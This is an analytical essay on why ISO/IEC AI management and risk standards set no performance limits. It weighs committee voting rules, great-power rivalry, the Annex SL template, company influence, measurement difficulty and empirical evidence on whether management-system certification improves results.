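Suppose 36 P-members and four other national bodies vote on a draft. At least 24 P-members have to approve it, and 11 negative votes will defeat it. The United States and China have one vote each, so they would need nine more negative votes to defeat the draft. If they disliked it for opposite reasons, a change that won one of them over might make the other more hostile, but the rest of the committee could pass the draft without either country's vote.

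The European countries are better placed to block a draft. A membership list from about 2024 includes 16 EU countries among SC 42's P-members: Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain and Sweden. Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are on it too. In the example above, votes against the draft from 11 of the 16 EU countries could defeat it. Each national body works out its own position, but a shared law gives the EU countries a reason to vote together.

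The committee has grown since then, and the number needed depends on turnout. The table assumes that all 16 EU countries are still P-members and vote no, and that everyone else who votes is in favour.

| Who votes | P-member approvals needed | P-member negatives that defeat the draft | Can the 16 defeat it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 P-members, no others | 20 | 8 | Yes |
| 36 P-members, 4 others | 24 | 11 | Yes |
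| 49 P-members, no others | 33 | 13 | Yes |
| 49 P-members, 26 others | 33 | 17 | No, one vote short |

The first row shows what happens if 20 of the 49 P-members abstain. The rules encourage abstention, because a P-member that fails to vote can lose its status, while one that abstains is treated as having taken part. A country with no view on a draft will therefore tend to abstain, and Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that members from the Global South often did so. Abstentions aren't counted in the result, so every few of them reduce the number of votes needed to stop a draft. With 20 abstentions, eight countries could stop it.

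Two votes are still far short of eight, and a large company might find the other six more easily than a government could. Barrett imagines an American firm with technical experts in offices in London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney, who take part in standards work for the countries where they live. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that big technology companies do place experts in several national committees and influence the committees' positions. If such a coalition weakened a draft, the votes would reflect commercial interests rather than geopolitics.

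### How strict a text could pass

A simple model shows how much the voting rule matters. It is a version of Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's 1978 model, in which voters must choose between a proposal and whatever happens if they reject it.

Let *s* stand for how strict a text is, with 0 meaning no standard at all. Each national body has an ideal level, *x*, and likes a text less the further it is from *x* in either direction. Having no standard is *x* away from that ideal, and a text stricter than the ideal is *s − x* away. The body therefore likes the stricter text at least as much as no standard if *s − x* is no greater than *x*, which means *s* can be at most 2*x*. A body with an ideal of 3 will accept a text at 6, but it would rather have no standard than a text at 7.

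Suppose the least demanding of the 40 voting bodies in the example has an ideal of 1 and the eleventh least demanding has an ideal of 3. If everyone has to agree, the text can't go above 2, because the least demanding body would reject it. Under the actual rule, a draft survives ten negative votes, so the committee can lose the ten least demanding bodies and needs the support of only the eleventh and those above it. The eleventh accepts anything up to 6. Even if all ten negative votes come from P-members, 26 P-members are still in favour and 24 are enough. The vote therefore allows a text three times as strict as unanimity does.

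The exact limits depend on the simplifying assumption that a text one unit too strict is as bad as a text one unit too lax. A government worried about burdens on its companies might consider excess strictness worse. If it were twice as bad, each body would accept a text only up to 1.5*x*. The limits would then be 1.5 under unanimity and 4.5 under the vote, so the vote would still allow a text three times as strict.

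The position of the eleventh body matters far more. If its ideal were 1.2, the vote itself would cap the text at 2.4, and overriding the most reluctant countries would achieve very little. But then more than a quarter of the voters would want a very mild standard, which would explain why they got one without any rivalry between the United States and China.

In the same model, a new member can lower the lowest ideal but can't raise it, so if every member has to agree, growth in membership can lower the maximum but can't raise it. Under the voting rule, the maximum stays roughly where it was if the new members' views are spread like those of the existing members. SC 42's growth is therefore a problem for strict standards mainly if the committee insists on satisfying every member.

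Scharpf's trap appears when the committee revises a standard. Suppose the first edition came out at 2, and members will keep it if they can't agree on a second. The body with an ideal of 3 is 1 away from what it wants, so it will accept at most 4, whereas it would have accepted 6 before there was any standard. The least demanding body already finds the text too strict, so under unanimity the committee can't tighten it. A weak first edition therefore reduces what the committee can pass later.

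The model leaves out an important case, in which a country that wants a strict standard would rather have none than a weak one. It assumes such a country always prefers the weak one, which is closer to its ideal. But a weak international standard can be a nuisance to a country with strict laws, because the WTO's agreement encourages governments to base their technical regulations on international standards. Roberts and Ziosi point out that the agreement has broad exceptions, so the pressure is limited. Still, European national bodies might vote against a text because it is too lax, and they may well have enough votes to defeat it. That possibility would give the rest of the committee a reason to make the text stricter.

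If only a few states are reluctant, then, they can't weaken the text much through the ballot. Any serious weakening must happen mainly before the vote, while the committee is looking for consensus.

### What a large state can do with an objection

A large state can use sustained opposition to take up the committee's time, because the leadership has to try to resolve it, even though it is not a veto. The state can then offer wording that would settle the matter, such as "should" instead of "shall", or an example in an annex instead of a limit in a clause. The rest of the committee may accept simply because it wants to finish.

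How much this matters depends on how many objectors the leadership is willing to override. In the model, suppose the United States and China both have an ideal of 1 and the next least demanding country has an ideal of 2. A chair who waits for both to agree gets a text no stricter than 2. A chair who overrides only those two can go up to 4. Two objections can therefore halve the strictness of the draft that goes to ballot, even though they are far too few to affect the ballot itself.

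A large state's best argument is probably that its companies may ignore a standard it opposes, a possibility the voting rules don't mention. Standards are voluntary, and a text that American or Chinese companies ignore is worth less to everyone who trades with them. The chair can override the state's objection but can't make anyone use the standard. Luxembourg could make the same threat, but it would matter to few companies elsewhere.

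Minor procedural rules are harder to exploit. Committees can settle uncontroversial questions by circulating them for four weeks and treating silence as consent. If a single P-member objects, the committee manager has to withdraw the question, but it then goes to a vote, normally by simple majority, so the objection can delay a decision but not block it by itself. Tripathi similarly notes that in standards bodies generally, even powerful states "must build coalitions and adhere to procedural norms".

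A company's engineer can resist a limit in the working group before any national body has taken a position. Drafters may also leave a limit out because they expect the United States or China to object, which would weaken the text even though nobody had opposed the limit.

A single large country with no rivals could weaken the text in the same way. Rivalry adds to the effect only if countries resist a proposal because of where it came from, or if they want such different things that no limit would suit them all. An American objection to a limit proposed by China fits the argument, unless the United States is reluctant to accept any limit, whoever proposes it.

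### Conflict as delay in internet standards

Rivalry may also delay a standard without weakening it. The economist Timothy Simcoe tested this in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012). He studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards and decides by what it calls rough consensus. His data cover 1993 to 2003, when the internet was changing from a research network into a business and companies began to care a great deal about whose design became the standard. During the 1990s, the median time from first draft to finished specification rose from about seven months to about fifteen.

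The slowdown proves little by itself, since the technology was also becoming more complicated. Simcoe therefore compared the IETF's standards-track documents, which carry its endorsement and need consensus, with those published only for information or as experiments, where less is at stake and agreement matters less. He estimated how commercial each working group was from the email addresses of participants in its discussions, a measure he called the suit-to-beard ratio. Where companies were more involved, standards-track documents took longer relative to the others, as one would expect if arguments over who gains were holding them up.

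There are good reasons not to apply this result directly to SC 42. IETF participants are individuals, and many of their disputes are about which of several incompatible designs to adopt. Combining half of one protocol with half of another may not work at all, so both sides have reason to hold out. It is easier to compromise on how strict a standard should be. If one country wants an error limit of 2% and another wants 10%, they can settle on 6% or agree to leave the number out. Simcoe also measured how long the documents took, so his study doesn't show whether they became weaker as well as later.

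His result is a reason to check how long the work took. ISO/IEC 42001 took just under three years from the approval of its project plan to its final ballot, which doesn't look like a bitter deadlock. But that timing doesn't rule out the possibility that the committee gave up on limits early, since doing so would also have avoided delay.

### Other ways out of a deadlock

Delay is a risky way to handle disagreement in ISO and IEC. Under the current Directives, ISO/IEC automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached the enquiry stage six months before its 36-month limit, so members have two and a half years to settle their differences, plus any extension. This helps whoever would be content with no standard, because that side only has to wait. The others may accept a weaker text to save the project, so a deadline meant to speed up the work could weaken the standard. The limit excludes time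 that laboratories spend trying out a test method and comparing their results, which should help anyone who wants performance requirements.

Members can also settle for a document with less authority, such as a Technical Specification. ISO and IEC's management board can tell a committee's secretariat to submit its latest draft for publication as one. This can save the content, though it may look like a defeat to those who wanted a full standard. A Technical Specification that sets a firm limit constrains its users more than an International Standard that leaves the limit out.

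A menu of options lets each side keep its preferred content. In the 1980s, for example, a committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers couldn't choose between Ethernet and two rival network designs, token bus and token ring. It standardised all three, and ISO later adopted them as separate parts of one series. Buyers then chose Ethernet. A safety standard could offer a set of grades. An AI standard might define four levels of wrongful rejection for CV screeners, say 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, with one test method for all four. Governments and customers could then require whichever level they wanted.

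Countries that want stricter rules can also pursue them outside ISO/IEC. The EU has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support its AI Act, and Roberts and Ziosi expect some of these to diverge from the international ones. Because European national bodies have this other route to strict limits, they have less reason to hold out for them in SC 42. An international text could therefore end up mild even if nobody had persuaded the Europeans that weaker limits were better.

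Finally, the committee can leave the choice to the user, as ISO/IEC 42001 does with its risk criteria. This is much less useful to a customer than a menu of defined levels, even though it allows unlimited options. If a standard defines four levels, a customer can ask for level 2 and know what to expect. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the two employers who set their limits at 2% and 20% can both obtain a certificate, and a customer can't tell from the certificates which employer set which limit.

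The lack of grades in ISO/IEC 42001 is a problem for the rivalry argument. If countries had disagreed only about how strict to be, a set of grades would have given each one a level it could accept, and IEC 61508 had already shown how to write one. Perhaps some members objected even to optional limits, which a regulator could later make compulsory. It is also possible that nobody proposed grades.

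## The argument that other causes keep the standards generic

Adding grades of safety to ISO/IEC 42001 would have conflicted with a rule about its format. Annex SL, the part of ISO's procedures that governs management system standards, excludes test methods and "performance levels (i.e. setting of limits)" for the products or services of the organisation that uses the standard. ISO/IEC made this exclusion a prohibition in the 2021 edition of the procedures. A maximum rate of wrongful rejections for a CV screener is such a limit, so even if every member of SC 42 had wanted one, the committee would have had to leave it out or persuade ISO to make an exception.

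ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 might be much the same even if the United States, China and the EU countries had no disagreements. The likely causes of their generic content are the format, the companies that employ the experts, the difficulty of measuring AI systems and the breadth of the subject.

The rule was softer when SC 42 chose the format. The 2020 edition has "should not" where the next edition has "shall not", so the committee approved its project under a recommendation and did most of the drafting under a prohibition. Annex SL also belonged to ISO's supplement to the Directives, while SC 42 worked under JTC 1's. But one of the annex's examples is ISO/IEC 27001, JTC 1's standard for managing information security, and SC 42 carried out the justification study that the annex requires. ISO says the 2026 Directives reorganise these provisions without changing how committees develop such standards,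 so a second edition of ISO/IEC 42001 will probably face the same exclusion.

None of this explains ISO/IEC 23894, but a document modelled on ISO 31000's guidance hardly needs it.

### How much of ISO/IEC 42001 came from the template

Annex SL also prescribes the harmonized structure, a template of clause titles, core text and definitions for every management system standard. A committee can add to the template as long as it doesn't contradict it. To change or delete a sentence, the committee has to show that the standard's subject makes the sentence unworkable, and report the deviation to ISO. Drafts show template text in blue and the committee's own text in black, but the published standard drops the colours.

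Comparing the published text with the template gives a rough idea of what was blue. Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 have 32 subclauses at the lowest level, and 26 of them correspond to the template. SC 42 added the other six, on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. A count of sentences containing "shall" shows how unevenly the committee's own work is spread:

| Part of ISO/IEC 42001 | Sentences with "shall" | From the template | Added by SC 42 |
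|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses 4 and 5 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.3 | 11 | 2 | 9 |

The template has about 29 more such sentences, on objectives, training, record-keeping, internal audits and similar matters. If SC 42 kept those and added 15 to 20 of its own for the remaining subclauses, roughly 60% of the obligations in clauses 4 to 10 come from the template.

Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 includes a requirement that has nothing to do with AI: "The organization shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue." The sentence comes from ISO's template for management system standards, not from an SC 42 view on the electricity that data centres use. It goes back to September 2021, when ISO's members signed a declaration on fighting climate change through standards. According to ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* (2023), ISO's management board then asked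 the leaders of all the committees with management system standards to suggest a change to the template. They agreed on this sentence and a related note, and ISO's members voted on both between 24 March and 16 June 2023.

The sentence probably entered the AI standard late. BSI, the UK's national standards body, published its copy of the enquiry draft, *BS ISO/IEC 42001. Information Technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2022), four months before that vote opened. ISO/IEC's final draft is dated 22 September 2023, three months after the vote closed. In February 2024, ISO added the same sentence to 31 existing standards, including those for sustainable cocoa, railway quality and adventure tourism, according to its announcement with the International Accreditation Forum, an association of the bodies that check certifiers (IAF/ISO, 2024). An obligation can therefore enter an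 AI standard without any AI expert having argued for it.

But the template is itself the product of a worldwide vote. The climate sentence only requires an organisation to decide whether climate change matters to it, and IAF/ISO pointed out that the old wording already covered every relevant issue. The need for broad agreement may well have kept the requirement mild. If so, consensus weakened the text, though not because of American and Chinese rivalry over AI.

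The bigger difficulty is that SC 42 wrote the clauses that matter most for safety. The template doesn't require an organisation to set risk criteria, compare its controls with Annex A or have management accept the remaining risk. The committee seems to have taken most of this procedure from ISO/IEC 27001, which also has an organisation set its own criteria, check its controls against an Annex A and justify exclusions in a statement of applicability. Borrowing is a more ordinary explanation than a standoff between great powers, and it would account for the similarity of the two texts.

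Even so, the rule against limits applies only to products and services, so SC 42 could have placed stricter duties on the organisation, such as publishing its risk criteria or having someone outside the company approve the remaining risk. The template can't explain why clause 6 contains neither duty.

### Who chose a management system standard

The template applies only after a committee has decided to write a management system standard. SC 42 began with one, but it could have started by setting maximum error rates for a few common uses of AI.

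Annex SL requires the proposer to state in the justification study whether the planned standard will include performance levels, so the people behind the proposal must have considered limits at that stage. If some countries favoured a management system standard because it would keep limits out of the discussion, they used the Annex SL template to weaken the text, and it is not a rival explanation for that weakness.

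The study should show whether that happened, since the proposer also has to list the bodies known to support or oppose the standard. Without that information, an innocent motive is at least as plausible. ISO/IEC 27001 and the quality standard ISO 9001 had already created a large business in certificates, and auditors and customers knew how to use them. A committee that wanted companies to adopt its first major standard quickly had good reason to copy a successful format.

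The choice of format also explains the lack of limits in only one document. SC 42 doesn't seem to have set limits in its standards for classifiers, data quality or robustness either, though nothing in Annex SL stopped it from doing so.

### Companies in the national delegations

Standards work takes a lot of time, which favours people whose employers pay for it. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

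India's proposed delegation is one example. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Thirty Seventh Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2024) is an agenda of the committee that prepares India's positions for SC 42. It lists 14 proposed delegates to SC 42's October 2024 meetings at Versailles, eight of whom worked for companies. Three came from Tata Consultancy Services, two from Infosys and one each from Intel, ABB and Samsung, the last three of which have their headquarters outside India. The committee had also invited people from Google India and KPMG India to take part, and Qualcomm India and a company owned by IBM had asked to join.

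One delegation isn't enough to generalize about all 49, but it shows how a multinational can take part in a country far from its head office. Its employees can also edit documents as well as attend meetings. An Intel engineer was editing SC 42's specification on verification and validation, and an ABB engineer had edited its guidelines for AI applications.

Companies have several reasons to like a certifiable standard that sets no limits, the first being that none of their products can fail it. Annex SL encourages combined audits, so a company that already has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can add the AI standard at modest extra cost. A certificate for the organisation also outlasts any one model. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that certifying the organisation may be better because language models change so often that a model's certificate might soon lose its value. Roberts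 and Ziosi cite Infosys and Anthropic as evidence that companies have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001.

This evidence shows motive and opportunity, but not what anyone said in a working group. An expert's employer is a poor guide to that expert's position on a particular clause. The same Bureau of Indian Standards agenda records that India approved a draft on data quality measures and proposed a project on assessing the reliability of AI systems, neither of which suggests hostility to measurement. Companies also disagree with one another. For example, the maker of an unusually accurate CV screener would gain from a limit that its competitors couldn't meet.

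The developers of the most advanced models also can't have done much of the weakening themselves. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that several of them, including OpenAI, were largely absent from this work. They had no tradition of taking part and little need to, because a chatbot works without an international safety standard, whereas a railway company needs a common gauge before its trains can use another company's track.

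If companies are the main cause, the pattern of objections should differ from the one rivalry would produce. A multinational that supplies experts to the American, Indian and German committees will tend to bring their positions closer together, so the committees would jointly oppose a limit, whoever proposed it.

### Whether anyone could have measured the result

A committee can't sensibly set a pass mark for something that nobody knows how to test. Roberts and Ziosi offer the most direct evidence on this for AI standards, though their case study covers only fairness in language models. They deliberately chose varied interviewees from formal standards bodies, competing organisations such as business consortia, and governments and companies that use standards, so the study doesn't rely entirely on people with a stake in ISO and IEC. That variety doesn't make the sample representative, and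 the researchers don't claim that their case represents all of AI.

Roberts and Ziosi's findings differ sharply by type of system. Researchers know a good deal about reducing bias in a single-task classifier, such as one that sorts job applications. They can rebalance the training data, change the training method or correct the outputs. A language model produces text for thousands of purposes, and other companies build products on it, so there is no single set of decisions to count. Specialists agree less about how to standardise fairness for language models, which is a serious problem for a committee that needs consensus. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies like ISO should write process and management standards for well-understood problems, and leave detailed technical specifications to faster organisations.

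Their argument helps explain why SC 42 hasn't set limits for language models, but it can't explain the basic design of ISO/IEC 42001. The British copy of the enquiry draft came out on 14 November 2022, sixteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most of the drafting took place when classifiers were still the usual kind of AI system. TS 4213 gave the committee a test for classifiers such as CV screeners, and it could have worked on a limit for them.

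For fairness, better tests would solve only part of the problem. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A screener that makes no mistakes passes 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, below the 80% in the American four-fifths rule. To reach 80%, the screener would have to pass ten unqualified women, reject 13 qualified men, or do some of each. The error rate and the ratio of pass rates are both easy to calculate, but a strict limit on one conflicts with a strict limit on the other, so the committee would have to decide which matters more.

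Roberts and Ziosi note that one ISO/IEC report avoids the choice by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy, and doesn't deal directly with fairness. That may be sensible for a technical committee, but the obstacle here is a disagreement about values, which is close to the rivalry argument. For properties such as robustness, immature measurement is an explanation more independent of rivalry, because people in Washington and Beijing presumably want the same thing and may not know how to test for it.

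### One text for every organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 covers a bank's fraud detection, a hospital's scanner and a shop's chatbot. Under Annex SL, a management system standard should suit organisations of every size in all relevant sectors and cultures. No single failure rate could suit all of them, because wrongly blocking 1% of genuine messages is far less serious for a spam filter than failing to notice 1% of pedestrians is for a car.

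SC 42 writes standards for AI in general, and this breadth explains more of its output than the template does. Even TS 4213, which deals only with classifiers, has to work for both spam filters and scanners. Other ISO and IEC committees cover cars, medical devices and machinery, and they are better placed to decide how often those products may fail.

A general standard can still set demanding levels. IEC 61508 covers many industries by linking its grades of reliability to the seriousness of the hazard. A standard could also set a relative limit, requiring an AI system to make no more serious errors than the process it replaces. If human recruiters wrongly reject 8% of qualified applicants, the CV screener that replaces them would have to stay at or below 8%. A hospital would apply the same rule using its radiologists' error rate. The rule would leave gaps, because some systems replace nothing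 and many employers have never measured their recruiters' errors. Annex SL would probably keep the rule out of ISO/IEC 42001, but SC 42 could put it in another standard.

### The preference for performance requirements

ISO and IEC's drafting rules appear to count against all these explanations. Under Part 2 of the Directives, committees are to state requirements, whenever possible, as results a product must achieve rather than as a design it must follow. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade has a similar provision for governments' technical regulations, and its code of good practice extends the principle to standards bodies. The reason is partly commercial. A fire door standard that specifies steel of a certain thickness shuts out a manufacturer with a better material, whereas one that requires the door to hold back a fire for 60 minutes lets anyone who can make such a door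 sell it.

The preference for performance over design requirements is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it guides how a committee writes a product requirement but doesn't oblige the committee to write one. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation, and Annex SL keeps product limits out of it. Both sets of rules also allow exceptions, through phrases such as "whenever possible" and "wherever appropriate", which a committee could use where tests are immature or uses are too varied.

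Where an exception is harder to justify, as with classifiers that do one well-defined job, the general instruction to favour results over designs does weaken the view that SC 42 had no choice. The committee also had a method of measurement, and could have proposed a separate product standard, not subject to Annex SL, with limits for CV screeners, for example. Breadth and company interests may explain why it didn't, but so might an expectation that the United States, China and the EU countries would never agree on the limits.

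## The argument that process requirements are the right content

A standard for managing AI may work better without limits such as a maximum error rate. If so, it matters little whether the United States, China and the EU countries could have agreed on one, because a committee of close allies would have been right to publish much the same text. The case for this view comes from research on when it works for governments to tell companies to assess their own hazards, as they have long done in areas such as food safety and chemical production.

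### When planning rules make sense

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene. A technology rule prescribes equipment or a method, and a performance rule requires a result. Management-based regulation requires the company to plan by finding its own hazards, choosing its own precautions and checking that they work.

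One of their examples is HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), a food safety system that the US Department of Agriculture made compulsory for meat and poultry plants in rules it issued in 1996. A plant must identify what could contaminate its food at each step and the points where it can prevent this, such as a cooking stage. It sets a limit for each point, perhaps a minimum temperature, then monitors whether it meets the limit and keeps records. The plant chooses these limits itself, much as a company sets its own risk criteria under clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001.

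Coglianese and Lazer say two conditions favour such rules: the government can't easily measure the results it cares about, and companies differ so much, or change their technology so fast, that no single method suits them. A performance rule would usually be better if results were easy to measure, and the government could prescribe a method if companies were all alike. Contamination in meat is hard to measure because inspectors can't see bacteria and a plant may have to ship the meat before laboratory results arrive. The risk of a chemical accident is hard to measure because accidents are rare, so a dangerous plant can go years without one.

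Even when these conditions make planning rules better than the alternatives, the rules may fail if nobody enforces them. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a company pays *C* to plan and then gains or loses *M* by carrying out the plan. It doesn't know *M* in advance, so without enforcement it plans only if the expected value of *M* is greater than *C*, and it carries out the plan only if *M* turns out to be positive. If planning has a 10% chance of revealing a way to save $1 million, and otherwise reveals nothing worth doing, the expected value of *M* is $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that planning reveals a danger to the public that the government makes the company spend $2 million to fix, the expected value drops to minus $100,000, and the company would prefer not to plan.

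There is a good argument for letting companies set their own limits. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company can investigate its AI without committing in advance to an expensive repair, so it has less reason to avoid looking, but also less reason to make the repair. Coglianese and Lazer think the government usually has to enforce both the planning and the implementation. If it can't judge the planning, they think companies will probably choose whichever plan costs them least.

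### How well AI meets the conditions

AI easily meets the condition about variety. According to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from the Estonian standards body EVS, 20% of enterprises in the EU used AI in 2025, and a bank, a farm and a hospital will use it for very different things. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a standard that prescribed a particular technique could be out of date before the committee finished it.

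Whether AI meets the condition about measurement depends on the system. Anyone with a good sample of applicants can measure a CV screener's wrongful rejections, and SC 42 has published a method for doing so. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, a performance rule should usually work better for such a system.

Rare and severe failures are much harder to measure. A standard might limit an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, to one disastrous action per ten million tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a limit *p*, a tester would need to run *n* independent trials without a failure, where (1 − *p*)ⁿ is no more than 0.05. For small *p*, *n* is about 3/*p*, or 30 million trials here. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and the developer might have replaced the model before the tester finished. It is reasonable to ask the developer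 of such a system to look for hazards and guard against them, since nobody could verify that it met the limit.

So the theory supports process requirements much more strongly for the most capable and unpredictable systems than for simple ones that do a single job, though ISO/IEC 42001 covers both.

The theory also relies on companies knowing their own risks better than an inspector does. That is probably true of a meat plant. But an employer that buys a CV screener may know little about how the developer trained the model, and the developer knows little about the employer's vacancies and applicants. The controls in Annex A on suppliers and customers should help them share this information. With the most advanced models, even the developer can't fully explain why the model behaves as it does, so its advantage over an inspector is smaller than a meat plant's.

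Enforcement has been difficult even in the food industry. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations of the HACCP rules at 44 of them. In 42 cases, this was because the hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors in these plants all the time, but they could check whether a plant followed its plan and lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Certifiers of AI management systems will face the same problem and will visit far less often.

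### Whether certification changes results

A standard that sets no level of performance can still improve performance, and researchers have tested this for older management system standards. Their main difficulty is self-selection. Certification is voluntary and costs careful companies less, because they already do most of what the auditor looks for. Certified companies could therefore have better results even if certification changed nothing.

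Suppose one group of workplaces gets certified and its injuries fall from 50 a year to 36, while injuries in an equally large uncertified group fall from 100 to 90. The certified group was safer to begin with, and injuries fell in both groups, so comparing 36 with 90 would overstate the effect of certification as a 60% reduction. If the certified group had followed the other group's 10% decline, it would have had 45 injuries, so certification reduced injuries by at most 20%, from 45 to 36. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes lasting differences between the groups, but the estimate can be wrong if something else changes at the same time as certification. For example, a new safety manager might reduce injuries and also apply for the certificate.

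#### Injuries at work

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, used this method to study OHSAS 18001, a health and safety standard since replaced by ISO 45001. They combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces, and matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones. The certified workplaces were already safer before certification. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

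The sample was fairly small. BSI, which sells certification, puts it at roughly 300 certified workplaces in *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* (2022). According to Bureau Veritas, another certifier, the certification data came from the Independent International Organisation for Certification, which represents certifiers. Certifiers have an interest in the result, but they had no control over the government's injury figures.

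A larger Danish study is less encouraging. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) linked a register of certified workplaces to national accident records for 2010 to 2018. It compared 805 workplaces that obtained certification with 12,297 matched workplaces that didn't. The risk of a severe accident in the first group was already 14% lower two years before certification and was 15% lower three years after, which is practically no change. Less serious accidents didn't become rarer either.

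Dyreborg and colleagues suggest that safer workplaces choose to get certified, or that workplaces improve while preparing for their first audit. If the second explanation is right, the standard did reduce accidents, but too early for the study to detect. This may account for part of the disagreement with the American study, which used safety records going back several years before certification. Danish law also requires employers to assess workplace risks, so a voluntary standard may add less.

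#### Pollution and environmental law

ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, doesn't limit how much a factory may emit. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) still found that certified factories cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. They studied over 3,000 major sources of air pollution in the United States and controlled for each facility's past emissions, compliance record and decision to seek certification.

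Potoski and Prakash's companion paper, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, is more useful for judging the size of the effect, although it measures compliance with clean air law instead of emissions. They analysed 3,709 facilities, of which 151 had certificates by December 2001. They estimate that certification reduced the share of months in which a facility was out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or nearly two months over the two years they studied. Facilities were out of compliance for less than three months on average. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about a week to almost three and a half months.

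To deal with self-selection, Potoski and Prakash estimated how likely each facility was to seek certification, using its size, inspections, past compliance and other characteristics, then adjusted the comparison. The adjustment relies partly on the assumption that emissions influence whether a facility gets certified but don't otherwise affect its compliance. This could be wrong, since a plant that emits more may have more equipment that could put it in violation, but they report that the result doesn't depend on the assumption. The timing is a bigger concern, because they counted every facility certified by the end of 2001 but measured compliance from the start of 2000. Some of the good behaviour may therefore have come before certification.

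Self-selection can also work in the opposite direction. Blackman (2011), in *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?*, used data on more than 80,000 Mexican facilities, including 298 certified to ISO 14001. Plants that regulators had recently fined were more likely to get certified, perhaps to improve their reputation. Blackman matched the certified plants with similar uncertified ones and found that regulators later fined both groups equally often. Fines are a crude measure of compliance, because a plant that no inspector visits won't get one, but the study gives little reason to expect certification to improve compliance much.

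Other studies also suggest that the effect depends on circumstances. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) examined American makers of transport equipment and found that the standard showed more promise for reducing on-site pollution at large firms than at small ones. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) found that the effect depends on how strict a country's own regulations are. Blackman also cites an American study in which factories that adopted an environmental management system reduced their toxic emissions, but certification made no further difference. If AI is similar, a company could get most of the benefit of ISO/IEC 42001 by using it without paying an auditor.

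#### Compulsory planning

When planning is compulsory, careful companies can't select themselves into the group under study. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied such a requirement in 14 American states, where manufacturing plants had to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. She found that releases fell more at the plants these rules covered than at plants elsewhere. But states choose whether to adopt such rules, and those that do may differ in other ways. The plants also report their own releases, so a researcher can't always tell whether a plant polluted less or reported less completely.

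Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to write a plan but doesn't require them to carry it out. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities said they had implemented at least some of the projects they had identified. Planning had apparently revealed changes that were in the companies' own interest. The state reported a 41% fall in toxic chemical use between 1990 and 1999 and attributed part of it to the law, but neighbouring states without such laws also reduced their toxic emissions faster than the national average.

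#### Certificates without changes in practice

Some companies get a certificate and then do very little with the system it certifies. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), Aravind and Christmann found in 2011 that firms that put little time and money into maintaining their ISO 14001 systems did not differ significantly in environmental results from firms without the standard. The effects behind an average therefore probably vary widely between firms. If half the workplaces in the American injury study had changed nothing, injuries at the other half would have had to fall by about 40% to produce the 20% average.

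These studies make it hard to dismiss process requirements as paperwork, since some organisations do improve, sometimes by a lot, but the improvement isn't dependable. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that such strategies deserve more attention but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

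### Who has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO's annual survey is the usual source for the number of certificates, but Global STD's summary of it, *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), doesn't list ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard. The summary lists 16 management system standards, from ISO 9001 with nearly 1.5 million certificates to ISO 29001 with 26. ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard that ISO/IEC 42001 resembles, had 96,709.

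Some large AI companies have certificates. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced one in November 2024 for its Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe services. Anthropic followed in January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, which also lists IBM's Granite models, the automation company UiPath and Changi Airport in Singapore. AWS announced its certificate two months before Anthropic, although the handbook calls Anthropic's the first.

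AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025, and the auditor reported nothing for it to correct. The audit result doesn't show how often Textract, AWS's service for extracting text from scanned documents, misreads a handwritten medical form. A customer who wants to know would have to test it or ask AWS for figures.

#### What the auditors check

ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for these auditors, came out eight months after AWS announced its certificate. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for organisations that certify management systems. Under that standard, the auditor first examines the company's documents and then checks whether the company follows them in practice. After that, the auditor carries out a surveillance audit at least once a year and a full reassessment every three years.

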